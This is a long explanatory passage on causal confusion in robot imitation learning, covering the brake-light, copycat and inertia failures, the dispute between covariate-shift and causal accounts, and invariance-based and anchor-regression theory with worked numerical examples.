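# Does a robot policy that relies on causal features generalise better to new environments?

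## What does it mean for a policy to depend on causal features?

In robot learning, a policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. The observations are mostly camera images and readings from the robot's joints, often with an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and the actions are motor commands. Training covers a limited number of rooms, objects and arrangements, but the people who build robots want them to work in places that the training data did not include. Some features of a scene determine which action is right. For example, to grasp a cup, a robot has to move its gripper to wherever the cup is. Other features, such as the colour of the wall, only happened to be present during training. Many researchers expect a policy that relies on the determining features to generalise better, that is, to keep working when the surroundings change. Whether it does depends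 largely on what "relies on" means and on how the surroundings change.

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person performs the task, typically by steering the robot arm, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's chosen action at each moment. Behaviour cloning, the most direct form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning on these recordings to adjust the policy until it gives high probability to the demonstrated actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of actions in the dataset, given the observations. This objective does not refer to the demonstrator's reasons. For example, a recording may show that the arm went to the left side of the counter, but not what the demonstrator wanted there.

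Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the large-scale version of the same idea. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained on robot data to output robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. A recent example is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind introduced in November as its most capable VLA (Parada, 2026). Web pretraining gives a VLA broad knowledge of what objects are and what they look like. But it still learns which movements to make in a scene mainly from robot data, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its demonstrations much as a small policy can.

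### Two causal questions

Suppose a robot learns to grasp a cup from demonstrations in which the cup stands in many different places on a kitchen counter, but always with a bowl just to its left, and someone then moves the bowl. This example comes from *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a training method where human teachers mark the objects that matter. In a similar coffee-making task, a robot trained with existing imitation methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and then could not make coffee once the bowl was gone. Dai and colleagues call this causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanied the expert's action for its cause.

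Discussions of robot policies often conflate two questions about which features are "causal". The first is which features of the scene determine the right action. For the grasping task, these include the position and orientation of the cup and the current position of the arm, but not the position of the bowl. The second is which inputs would change the trained policy's action if someone changed them, and these might well include the position of the bowl. Knowing the task is not enough to answer the second question, because two networks trained on the same data may depend on different inputs.

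*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes this distinction for algorithms in general. It separates the true features of an object from the corresponding inputs that a program receives, and treats the inputs as causes of the output, however the features are causally related in the outside world. An investigator can therefore find out which inputs drive a policy without a causal model of the kitchen. Judging whether the policy relies on the right inputs also requires an answer to the question about the task.

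Researchers have answered this question in slightly different ways. Dai and colleagues assume that the human demonstrator acts only on a compact set of task-relevant features and the state of the arm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, divide the image into three groups of regions. The first shows the robot's arm and gripper, the second shows the objects of the task and the surfaces that support them, and the third, the nuisance group, shows everything that does not physically interact with the task, such as wall colours, reflections and distractor objects. On their account, an ideal expert would choose the same actions from the first two groups as from the whole image. Regions are coarser than features. For example, the region that contains the cup shows both its position, which matters, and its colour, which usually does not.

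Whether a feature is causal depends on the task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the robot has to stack the other cups on top of the red one, so colour helps to determine the right action. The bowl's position also becomes a causal feature of the movement if the bowl stands between the gripper and the cup, because a sensible demonstrator steers around it. The cup-and-bowl example therefore assumes that the bowl is out of the way.

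A causal feature determines which action is right for the task. A nuisance feature does not affect which action is right. A correlated feature, such as the bowl's position, does not determine the right action either, but it accompanied the right action in the training data, so a policy could use it there in place of the causal feature.

Writers in this field, including Zhang and colleagues in their subtitle, use "causal understanding" to mean that the features that change a policy's action are the same ones that determine the correct action. This doesn't require an ability to reason about causes, so a one-line program that sends the gripper to the cup's coordinates would have it. A VLA that can explain why the bowl is irrelevant could still lack it if its gripper follows the bowl.

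### Intervention and the invariance condition

Recordings of the robot under training conditions cannot show which object the gripper follows, because whenever the bowl is on the left, the cup is too, and the gripper goes left. An experimenter can find out by intervening, which means setting a feature to a chosen value instead of just observing it. Here, the experimenter leaves the cup where it is, moves the bowl, and checks whether the action changes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) defines a causal model of an outcome as an account of how the outcome would change under various interventions. From here on, dependence means the degree to which changing a feature, with all else fixed, changes the policy's action.

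Because a policy is a function, an experimenter can alter the image and run the policy again without touching the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues blur random sets of image regions and measure how much the policy's action changes, which gives each region an Interventional Significance Score (ISS). The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring regions that lie on nuisance parts of the scene.

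Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write down what an ideal policy would satisfy. Let *a* be the action, *u* the causal features and *v* the features that do not determine the right action, whether or not they correlated with it in training. Then

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

Once the causal features are fixed, the remaining features do not change the probability of any action. If the cup stays in the same place, the robot should reach in the same way wherever the bowl is and whatever colour the wall is.

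In the training scenes, the bowl's position follows exactly from the cup's, so each *u* comes with only one bowl position. With no second position to compare, every policy satisfies the condition for the bowl on those scenes, even one that follows only the bowl. Tong and colleagues propose measuring violations with conditional mutual information, the information that *v* still carries about the action when *u* is known, but for the bowl this is also zero on the training scenes. To rule out a policy that follows the bowl, the condition must also cover combinations of *u* and *v* that the demonstrations never contained. It is a claim about interventions, although the notation looks like ordinary conditional probability.

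A small calculation shows how a policy can violate the condition and still score perfectly in training. Let *c* be the cup's position along the counter and *b* the bowl's, in centimetres, and let the bowl always stand 20 cm to the left, so that b = c − 20. The gripper should go to *c*. One policy sends it to *c*. Another sends it to b + 20. On every training scene the two give identical outputs, and so does any blend of them,

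gripper position = w·c + (1 − w)·(b + 20),

for any weight *w*. Now keep the cup at 60 and move the bowl from 40 to 70. The policy that follows the cup still goes to 60. The one that follows the bowl goes to 90 and closes on air, and an even blend goes to 75, which is no better for grasping purposes.

Dai and colleagues give the general version for linear policies. If some inputs are redundant, the matrix of training inputs has a null space, meaning that there are non-zero sets of weights *V* whose contribution is zero on every training scene. Adding such a *V* to the correct weights W* doesn't change any prediction on the training data. In the example, *V* puts weight 1 on the cup, −1 on the bowl and −20 on a constant, and the sum is always zero because c − b − 20 = 0. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place don't reduce the ambiguity. Dai and colleagues state the result for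 any non-zero correlation, which is too strong, since the algebra requires a perfect one. If the bowl were even occasionally out of its usual place, noiseless data would determine the correct weights for a linear policy. This isn't guaranteed with noisy demonstrations and a neural network, where a strong but imperfect correlation can still lead the policy to rely on the bowl. Training often settles on the wrong weights for a separate reason, which has to do with which features a network learns most easily.

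The blend also shows that dependence comes in degrees. With *w* at 0.95, moving the bowl by 30 cm shifts the gripper by 1.5 cm. This strictly violates the invariance condition, but a gripper with some clearance may still close around the cup, so the violation might go unnoticed in practice.

A policy that always made the same movement, whatever the camera showed, would also satisfy the equation, since its action depends on neither *u* nor *v*. For the two causal answers to match, the action must change in the right way when the cup moves. VLAs may fail this second condition. Zhang and colleagues cite reports of models whose actions follow a similar trend even when the visual input is completely masked. Kadam and Parsa describe tests on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, in which two widely used VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90% success to 0% when the objects were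 slightly away from their training positions. Memorised movements would produce this drop, but we can't tell from a success rate alone which input, if any, the policy was following.

### Three kinds of new environment

Out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions are those that differ from the training conditions. The term covers changes that place quite different demands on a policy, and the invariance condition is more relevant to some of these changes than to others.

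The change that looks mildest is a change in appearance, such as a repainted wall, evening light or a patterned cloth on the counter. The cup is somewhere it could have been in training and the right action is the same, but *v* has taken a value that training never included. The lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability* describes failures of this kind, in which the room, the lighting or the background changes while the task does not. A policy that meets the condition is safe here, provided that it can still make out the cup in the altered image. Other policies can fail even if the wall's colour did not correlate with anything in training. If the wall was white in every demonstration, training never determined how the policy should respond to a green one, and in the linear example a term proportional to the change in wall colour could be added without worsening the fit.

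When the bowl moves, by contrast, the cup, bowl, counter and light are all familiar, and only the relation between two of them has changed. Tong and colleagues define OOD as a setting that breaks the training correlation, for instance because *u* appears with a novel *v*. In such a setting, a policy that follows the cup and one that follows the bowl behave differently, because the terms that cancelled in training no longer cancel. The policy that follows the bowl might pass many tests with repainted walls but fail when the bowl moves. A study that varies only backgrounds and lighting can therefore miss a dependence on the wrong object.

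A new task can change which features determine the right action. If the instruction becomes "put the bowl in the sink", the bowl's position matters and the cup becomes the distraction, so a policy that had learned never to respond to bowls would be less suited to this task than to the old one. For a VLA, which takes the instruction as an input, the condition can at best hold separately for each instruction, with a different division into *u* and *v* each time. Even with the right division, the condition only rules out certain influences on the action. Meeting it does not give a policy the ability to unscrew a lid if no demonstration included unscrewing. Ignoring the background may still help a little, but only indirectly, because new tasks tend to come with new scenes.

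Zhang and colleagues, who set out to link causal understanding to generalisation, test their policy on 23 tasks that it did not see in training. Thirteen of these share something with the training tasks, such as a type of object or a basic movement like putting, while the other ten have no objects or actions in common with them. When the policy fails on one of those ten, the success rate does not show whether it was following the background or had never learned the skill.

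## Why do policies learn to use features that do not determine the right action?

In the cup-and-bowl example, the bowl appeared with the cup because someone had set up the kitchen that way. Similar correlations can arise without anyone arranging the scene, because a demonstrator's actions change what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that these correlations can make a policy fail at its task even when it predicts the expert's choices almost perfectly.

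### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates the problem with two driving policies that have the same architecture and are both trained by behaviour cloning. One receives camera images that show the road and the dashboard. The other receives images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so it is on in almost every frame where braking is the right action. The policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. Both policies predict the recorded actions well. On the road, however, the policy that sees the dashboard approaches a pedestrian with the light off, so it does not brake, and the light stays off. The policy with the masked dashboard drives well because it learned to respond to the pedestrian.

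Extra input rarely does this kind of damage in ordinary supervised learning, where the test data come from the same source as the training data, so the correlation still holds. A driving policy, unlike an image classifier, influences the next input it receives. The brake light reflects what the expert just did in the recordings, but what the policy just did on the road, so the correlation breaks as soon as the policy is in control, even on a street from the training data. If someone switched the light on by hand, the expert would not brake. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy has to match the expert's response to such interventions, p(A | do(X)), where *A* is the expert's action and do(X) means that someone sets the observation *X*.

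To test the idea, they added the previous action to the observations in five simulated environments: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators reached near-zero error on demonstrations held back from training. The rewards of imitators trained without the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the number lowered both the prediction error and the score in play, so a developer who checked only the prediction error would have picked the worse policy.

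The number on the screen is artificial, but de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in driving experiments that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted actions in held-out data better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions as the other policy, although the collision counts varied widely.

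Their remedy is to train policies for many possible answers to the question of what the expert responds to, and then to choose among them. If an observation consists of *n* separate variables, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2^n candidate causal graphs. A single network covers them all. At each training step, the computer draws a random list *G* of ones and zeros, blanks out the variables marked zero, and gives the network both the remaining variables and the list:

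π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. After training, any choice of *G* yields a policy that uses only the chosen variables.

The demonstrations alone were not enough to identify the correct *G*. In MountainCar, the nuisance variable carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's action, while the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71, so the strength of the correlation did not distinguish the nuisance variable from the causes. Standard causal discovery, which looks for information that remains once the previous state and action are known, also failed. The previous state and action determined the present state, so almost no information remained in any of the three variables.

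De Haan and colleagues therefore intervened in two ways. When an expert was available, they collected the situations in which the candidate policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do. Otherwise, they ran candidate policies for whole episodes and recorded the total reward. In both cases they fitted a score with one weight per variable, so they did not have to try every graph.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs and expert queries both identified the correct variables. Trial runs recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert for the right action in situations the policy reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then removed the harm from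 the added number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries did not work on any of the games.

The method also depends on having causes and nuisances in separate variables. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's variables, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Their study is strong evidence that an extra input can cause the failure, because they added that input themselves. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a real robot's camera images, where nobody knows the variables in advance.

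### The car that never starts

A problem similar to the brake light occurs naturally in driving data. A single image does not show how fast the car is moving, so developers often give the policy the car's speed as well. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that this creates what they call the inertia problem. In nearly all the recorded moments when the car is stopped, such as at a red light, the driver does not accelerate, so the policy learns to associate zero speed with staying put. Once the car stops for any reason, the policy keeps it stopped because its speed input is zero.

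Codevilla and colleagues measured this in CARLA, a driving simulator, by counting the episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. They kept the speed input, because speed helps to determine when to brake, but also trained the network to predict speed from the image so that it would learn visual cues about motion. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a stress test for the same problem that sets a driving policy's speed input to zero or to 100 metres per second.

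The copycat problem is the same difficulty, except that the policy relies on the previous action instead of the speed. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain it with a traffic light in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions per second, brakes for 20 seconds at a red light, and then drives for 10 seconds. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 299 of the 300 decisions right, missing only the one when the light turns green. During training, the previous action always comes from the driver, so this mistake doesn't carry over to the next decision. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so once it brakes, it keeps braking and never sets off.

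A policy that responded to the traffic light could get all 300 decisions right. But it would have to learn what a green light looks like and what it means, and this would help with only one of those decisions. The previous action is usually much easier to learn from, because the policy can often infer it from the difference between two successive frames. Wen and colleagues therefore expect policies to copy the previous action when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observations.

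They tested this on six simulated robots. The imitators received joint positions from two successive moments but no velocities. To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators in HalfCheetah never started moving.

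As a remedy, Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which compresses the observations, and a decoder, which turns the result into an action. They train another network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy, because the next action is usually similar. They therefore also give the adversary the true next action. Removing information that the two actions share then doesn't make the adversary's prediction worse, so the encoder learns to remove only information specific to the previous action. A further penalty limits how much information the encoder passes on.

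| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Wen and colleagues' method | DAgger* | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2240 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2170 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1270 | 1336 |

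*Average reward per episode. DAgger used 1,000 expert queries, or 500,000 for Humanoid.*

The method beat plain cloning in every task without access to the environment, though only slightly in Humanoid. In Hopper, the version with the adversary but without the further penalty had ten times plain cloning's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet earned more than twice the reward. Adding a second observation to the input helped plain cloning in five of the six tasks, so the extra input did not make these imitators worse overall. It gave them missing information about velocity as well as an opportunity to copy. Wen and colleagues report that their gains with camera images were not yet significant, which limits what we can conclude about robots that rely on cameras.

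### Is the mistake a causal one?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues had described the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes the current observation correlate with the expert's action even where the observation does not influence the action. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in those experiments was hidden from the learner. The expert therefore responds to an observation in the same way whether it arose naturally or someone set it, so P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s). Behaviour cloning would learn this response from unlimited data if the data covered all situations and the network could represent the expert.

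Their own diagnosis is covariate shift: the policy meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training, although the right response to each input has not changed. The policy's own actions produce the shift. For example, if it brakes by mistake, that braking becomes part of the next input and makes it brake again. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of steps in a task of *T* steps, isolated errors would add up to about *T*ε. If each error can lead to unfamiliar situations and further errors, the total can grow as *T*²ε. In a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in 1,000, that means about one error in the first case and up to 1,000 in the second.

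Whether errors compound in this way depends on the problem, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the "easy" regime, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data brings ε to zero and leaves no errors to compound.

In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the policy will reach. Let *C* be the largest factor by which the policy visits a situation more often than the expert did. If one wrong action adds at most one unit of loss, plain cloning's extra loss is at most the smaller of *TCε* and *T*²*ε*. With a simulator, the learner can do better by running the policy, recording the situations it reaches, and giving more weight to the demonstrations from those situations. For the car that never starts, this would mean more weight on the moments when the expert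 pulled away. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to *T*, if the estimated weights are accurate.

In the "hard" regime, the network cannot match the expert and the policy reaches situations that the expert never visited. Reweighting the demonstrations cannot help, because they contain no examples of these situations, so the learner has to query the expert again.

Spencer and colleagues also repeated common benchmark tests with stronger optimisation and different networks, and plain cloning did well. On MountainCar, which de Haan and colleagues had used, the expert scored −99.6 and plain cloning scored −107.8. Adding the previous action as an input did no harm there (−105.4), but on Walker2d it lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, with large variation between runs. These results suggest that some of the earlier failures came from poor training or unsuitable networks. They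 do not test the simulator method, because plain cloning left too little room for improvement.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Spencer and colleagues' argument requires data that cover all situations, and strongly correlated data lack situations in which the correlation breaks. They also grant that an unobserved confounder, such as something the driver can see but the car's sensors cannot detect, would make the policy perform poorly even with infinite data.

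*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examines this case. In its simplest example, a learner repeatedly chooses one of five levers. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert picks the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and receives feedback that the lever was incorrect.

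A learner trained only on the expert's recordings treats its own pull of a lever as if the expert had made it. An expert would be 36 times as likely to pull that lever if it were correct as if it were not (0.9 against 0.025). Negative feedback lowers the odds that the lever is correct by a factor of only four, so the learner still considers it nine times as likely to be correct as any other and pulls it again. If the learner instead treated its own pull as an intervention, which carries no information about what the expert knows, it would update only on the feedback and try another lever. In settings like this one, the learners that Swamy and colleagues trained on recordings alone were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 steps, and were right one time in five. Learners that trained on their own histories matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Here the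 error is causal in a strict sense, and it also produces the feedback loop that Spencer and colleagues describe.

### What more data and a simulator can fix

If de Haan and colleagues are right, more demonstrations should help only when they separate the candidate features, as with the cup and the bowl. Another hour of waiting at red lights would rarely separate them. According to Spencer and colleagues, more data is enough in the easy regime, but elsewhere the network cannot eliminate all of its error, and the remaining error can keep compounding. If the expert acts on information hidden from the policy, more recordings may not help at all.

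The evidence on whether more data helps is mixed. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the inertia problem grew with the amount of data, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the added hours. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in robot manipulation. It tested longer histories of observations in diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise. With half the usual number of demonstrations, long histories lowered success at pushing a T-shaped block and at a fitting task called "square", but not at simple lifting. The gap shrank with more data, and for the fitting task it was no longer statistically significant at twice the usual amount. Architecture also mattered a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues favour overfitting followed by covariate shift as the explanation,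 and the pattern fits it. However, they did not test which inputs their policies used, and they say that a rigorous test of causal confusion in diffusion policies remains to be done. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that, besides copying past actions, a policy can pick up other irrelevant patterns over time from long histories.

On both diagnoses, a simulator should help when a policy relies on the brake light or the previous action. Once the policy acts for itself, these features stop tracking what the expert would do, and its mistakes become visible. De Haan and colleagues use the rewards the policy earns to choose the right inputs, while Spencer and colleagues use the situations it reaches to reweight the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also support the general point with a test of generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitator practises in the environment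 until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Adding the previous action to the imitator's inputs made no significant difference to its rewards.

A simulator does not by itself stop a policy from relying on the bowl beside the cup. In a simulated copy of the training kitchen, a policy that follows the bowl would earn the same reward as one that follows the cup until someone moved the bowl. Simulation alone also does not help with other correlations that the robot's own actions leave intact, such as those between tasks and camera angles in robot datasets combined from separate collections. The dispute between de Haan and Spencer is mostly about correlations that the policy's own actions break.

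### Copying as an exact solution

In the inertia and copycat problems, copying is nearly right, and only the few moments when the car sets off penalise it in training. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where nothing in the training data penalises it. A large pretrained policy, the base model, stays unchanged, and a small network, the residual head, adds a correction to each of its actions. When the robot goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the head learns to predict a_h − a_b, where a_h is the operator's action and a_b is the action the base model would have taken.

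It seems natural to give the head the base model's action as an input, along with the camera images and the state of the arm. But if the head outputs a correction Δ, its training error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h,

which is also the error of an ordinary imitator that outputs a_b + Δ and tries to match the operator. Because the head receives a_b, it can subtract it exactly and replace it with any action it likes. Guo and colleagues prove that the two training problems therefore have the same solutions, whatever the training data.

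Suppose the base model would move the gripper to 62 cm and the operator moves it to 60. The head could learn to shift the gripper by −2 cm near this socket, which adjusts the base model's action. It could also learn to output 60 − a_b, where a_b is the base model's action, which cancels that action and replaces it with the head's own. Both solutions fit the takeover perfectly. More takeovers do not rule out the second solution, because the head's target is the operator's action minus a_b, so subtracting a_b is always correct.

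The cancellation does harm because the head has to learn the operator's whole action from a few takeovers, in situations where a much larger model had already failed. Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of placing a soft thermal pad. The base model, a VLA called π0.5, succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a head that did not receive the base action raised the success rate to 95.0%, while adding one that did receive it lowered the rate to 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out.

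Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and criticise Spencer and colleagues for denying that it exists. Their own case fits the name only loosely, because the base action does help determine the right correction, and the cancellation would remain valid in a new environment. The head fails to learn the rest of the correction, but a larger head with many more takeovers could in principle learn to match the operator. The harm therefore comes from limited data and a limited network, much as Spencer and colleagues would predict, although more data would not stop the copying. Withholding the base action makes the cancellation harder for a small network to learn, but if the base model always gave the same action for the same input, a large enough head could still work out that action from the images.

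## When does theory say that causal features generalise better?

The position of the cup still predicts the right action when conditions change, but brake lights, previous actions and bowls may not. Statisticians have formalised this intuition in theorems, mostly for a simpler problem than robot control. The problem is to predict a number from a list of measured features when the test data come from different conditions than the training data. For a policy that imitates an expert, the number is the expert's action.

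### The invariance argument

A structural causal model describes each variable in a scene as the output of a mechanism, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Repainting the wall or moving the bowl, for example, does not alter the mechanism that turns the cup's position into the expert's reach. Under such interventions, the probability of each action given its direct causes therefore stays the same, but its probability given other features, such as the bowl's position, can change completely.

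*Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) describes a causal model as robust to arbitrarily strong disturbances of anything except the response, and traces this idea to Haavelmo's work of 1943.

Whether a predictor that uses the causal features has the same error in every environment depends on the noise, as Kühne, Schur and Peters explain in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026). Suppose the action is a function of its direct causes plus noise that has mean zero and does not depend on them. A predictor that has learned this function then has the same squared error in every environment, equal to the variance of the noise. If the noise does depend on the causes, the best rule for predicting the action from them is still the same everywhere, but its error can vary. For example, if the expert reaches less precisely for distant cups, even a policy that uses the right features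 will make larger errors in a kitchen with more distant cups.

The argument also assumes that the predictor has learned the correct function for every input it will receive. Kühne and colleagues exclude the case where interventions move the features outside the range of the training data. For example, a robot trained at counter height may have to reach for a cup on a high shelf. The relation between the cup's position and the correct reach has not changed, but the network may never have learned it at that height.

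### A worst-case guarantee

In 2016, Peters and colleagues used invariance to discover causes. Their method looks for every set of features whose relation to the target is the same in all available environments, and keeps only the features that all these sets share. The environments must differ, because if they are all identical, even the empty set meets this condition and the method keeps no features to predict with.

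Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, who give this account of the method in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), wanted good predictions instead. Among the sets that pass the test, they choose the one that predicts best. Their main theorem concerns a target *Y*, a list of features *X*, and a subset *S* of those features. It has three assumptions:

1. Given the features in *S*, *Y* has the same distribution in all training environments.
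2. The same holds in the test environment.
3. The relation is linear, Y = α·X_S + ε, where the noise ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere.

Now let an adversary choose the test environment after seeing the predictor. The adversary may pick any distribution that satisfies the second assumption, apart from a technical restriction on densities. Let β_S be the predictor that regresses *Y* on the features in *S* and gives all others zero weight. The theorem is that no linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error:

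β_S minimises, over all β, the maximum over the adversary's choices P of E_P[(Y − β·X)²].

The predictor β_S has the same error, the variance of ε, whatever environment the adversary chooses. But the adversary can always choose an environment where the features outside *S* are pure noise. In that environment, those features don't help predict *Y*, so every other predictor has an error of at least the variance of ε.

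The direct causes of *Y* form a suitable set *S* if the environments differ only through interventions on other variables. Training data can test the first assumption, that *Y* depends on *S* in the same way in every training environment, but not the second, that this also holds in new environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without an assumption like the second. That assumption fails for a robot if the cups in a new kitchen are slippery and need a firmer grip, but the policy's features do not show how slippery a cup is.

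The theorem also does not determine which invariant set to use. Kühne and colleagues point out that the adversary's options depend on *S*, so if several sets are invariant, each is optimal against its own adversary. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using all the stable features can lead to a larger worst-case error than using only some of them.

### An example with numbers

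Real environments are rarely chosen by an adversary, and a small example shows how much this matters. Let *X* be a causal feature, and let the expert's action be

Y = X + N.

A second signal follows the action, as the brake light follows braking:

Z = sY + M.

*X*, *N* and *M* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and *s* is 1 in training. Predicting *Y* from *X* alone leaves the error *N*, so the expected squared error is 1 for every value of *s*. The best linear predictor in training is (X + Z)/2. Its error is

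Y − (X + Z)/2 = (1 − s)X/2 + (1 − s/2)N − M/2,

and the expected square of this is (s² − 3s + 3)/2. The table also includes a compromise that gives *Z* half as much weight.

| s | X alone | (3X + Z)/4 | (X + Z)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.88 | 3.50 |

*Expected squared error in an environment with the given value of s.*

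The predictor that does best in training does worse than *X* alone once *s* falls below about 0.38, so the signal can lose more than half its strength before ignoring it is better. If *s* might reach zero or turn negative, *X* alone is the safest choice. If *s* will stay above 0.5, both predictors that use *Z* are better than *X* alone. The best choice depends on the size of the shift, so knowing which feature is causal is not enough to choose a predictor.

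Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model of this form in which *s* varies at random between environments. If *s* averages zero, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as one trained on the pooled data. Otherwise, it is sure to do better only when *s* varies enough. In the example, suppose *s* averages 1 in the new environments and has variance *v*. The average error of (X + Z)/2 is then (1 + v)/2, so *X* alone has a lower average error only if *v* exceeds 1.

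*Z* helps because it carries information about *N*, the part of the action that *X* does not explain. The less *N* varies, the less *Z* helps. If the variance of *N* were 0.01, the best training predictor would give *Z* a weight of only about 0.01. The cup-and-bowl example had no such noise, so adding the bowl's position could not improve a prediction based on the cup's position. A real policy has more to gain from correlated features because it sees images instead of coordinates. If a box hides half of the cup, a fully visible bowl may well improve the estimate of where the cup is.

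A smaller squared error also does not necessarily make the robot more successful. Predicting *N* is useful if it comes from something that the expert saw and the policy cannot see, but if *N* is the unsteadiness of the operator's hand, predicting it reduces the error without improving the robot's grasp.

### Choosing a compromise

Anchor regression is a systematic way to choose such a compromise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced it in *Anchor regression* (2018). It requires a variable *A*, the anchor, that records a source of variation in the training data, such as the location or the experimental batch. The method splits the prediction error into the part that *A* predicts linearly and the remainder, and then minimises

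E[(remainder)²] + γ·E[(part predicted by A)²].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ adds a penalty for errors that differ systematically between, say, one kitchen and another. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal coefficients if *A* influences the target only through the features and is unconnected to hidden causes.

Their first theorem assumes a linear model and shows that the penalised training error equals the largest error possible under shifts of the kind that *A* produced in training, up to a size set by γ. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how large a shift to prepare for. The causal coefficients correspond to preparing for shifts of unlimited size.

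In one of their examples, a hidden variable *H* influences both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

*A* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *H* and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of *X* on *Y* is 1. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, because *X* also carries information about *H*. At test time a constant *t* replaces *A*, which shifts *X*. These equations give the following errors:

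| Shift t | Causal coefficient (1.00) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Least squares (1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.10 | 3.67 |
| 1.8 | 5.00 | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 4.76 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 6.06 | 14.33 |

*Expected squared error under a shift of X by t.*

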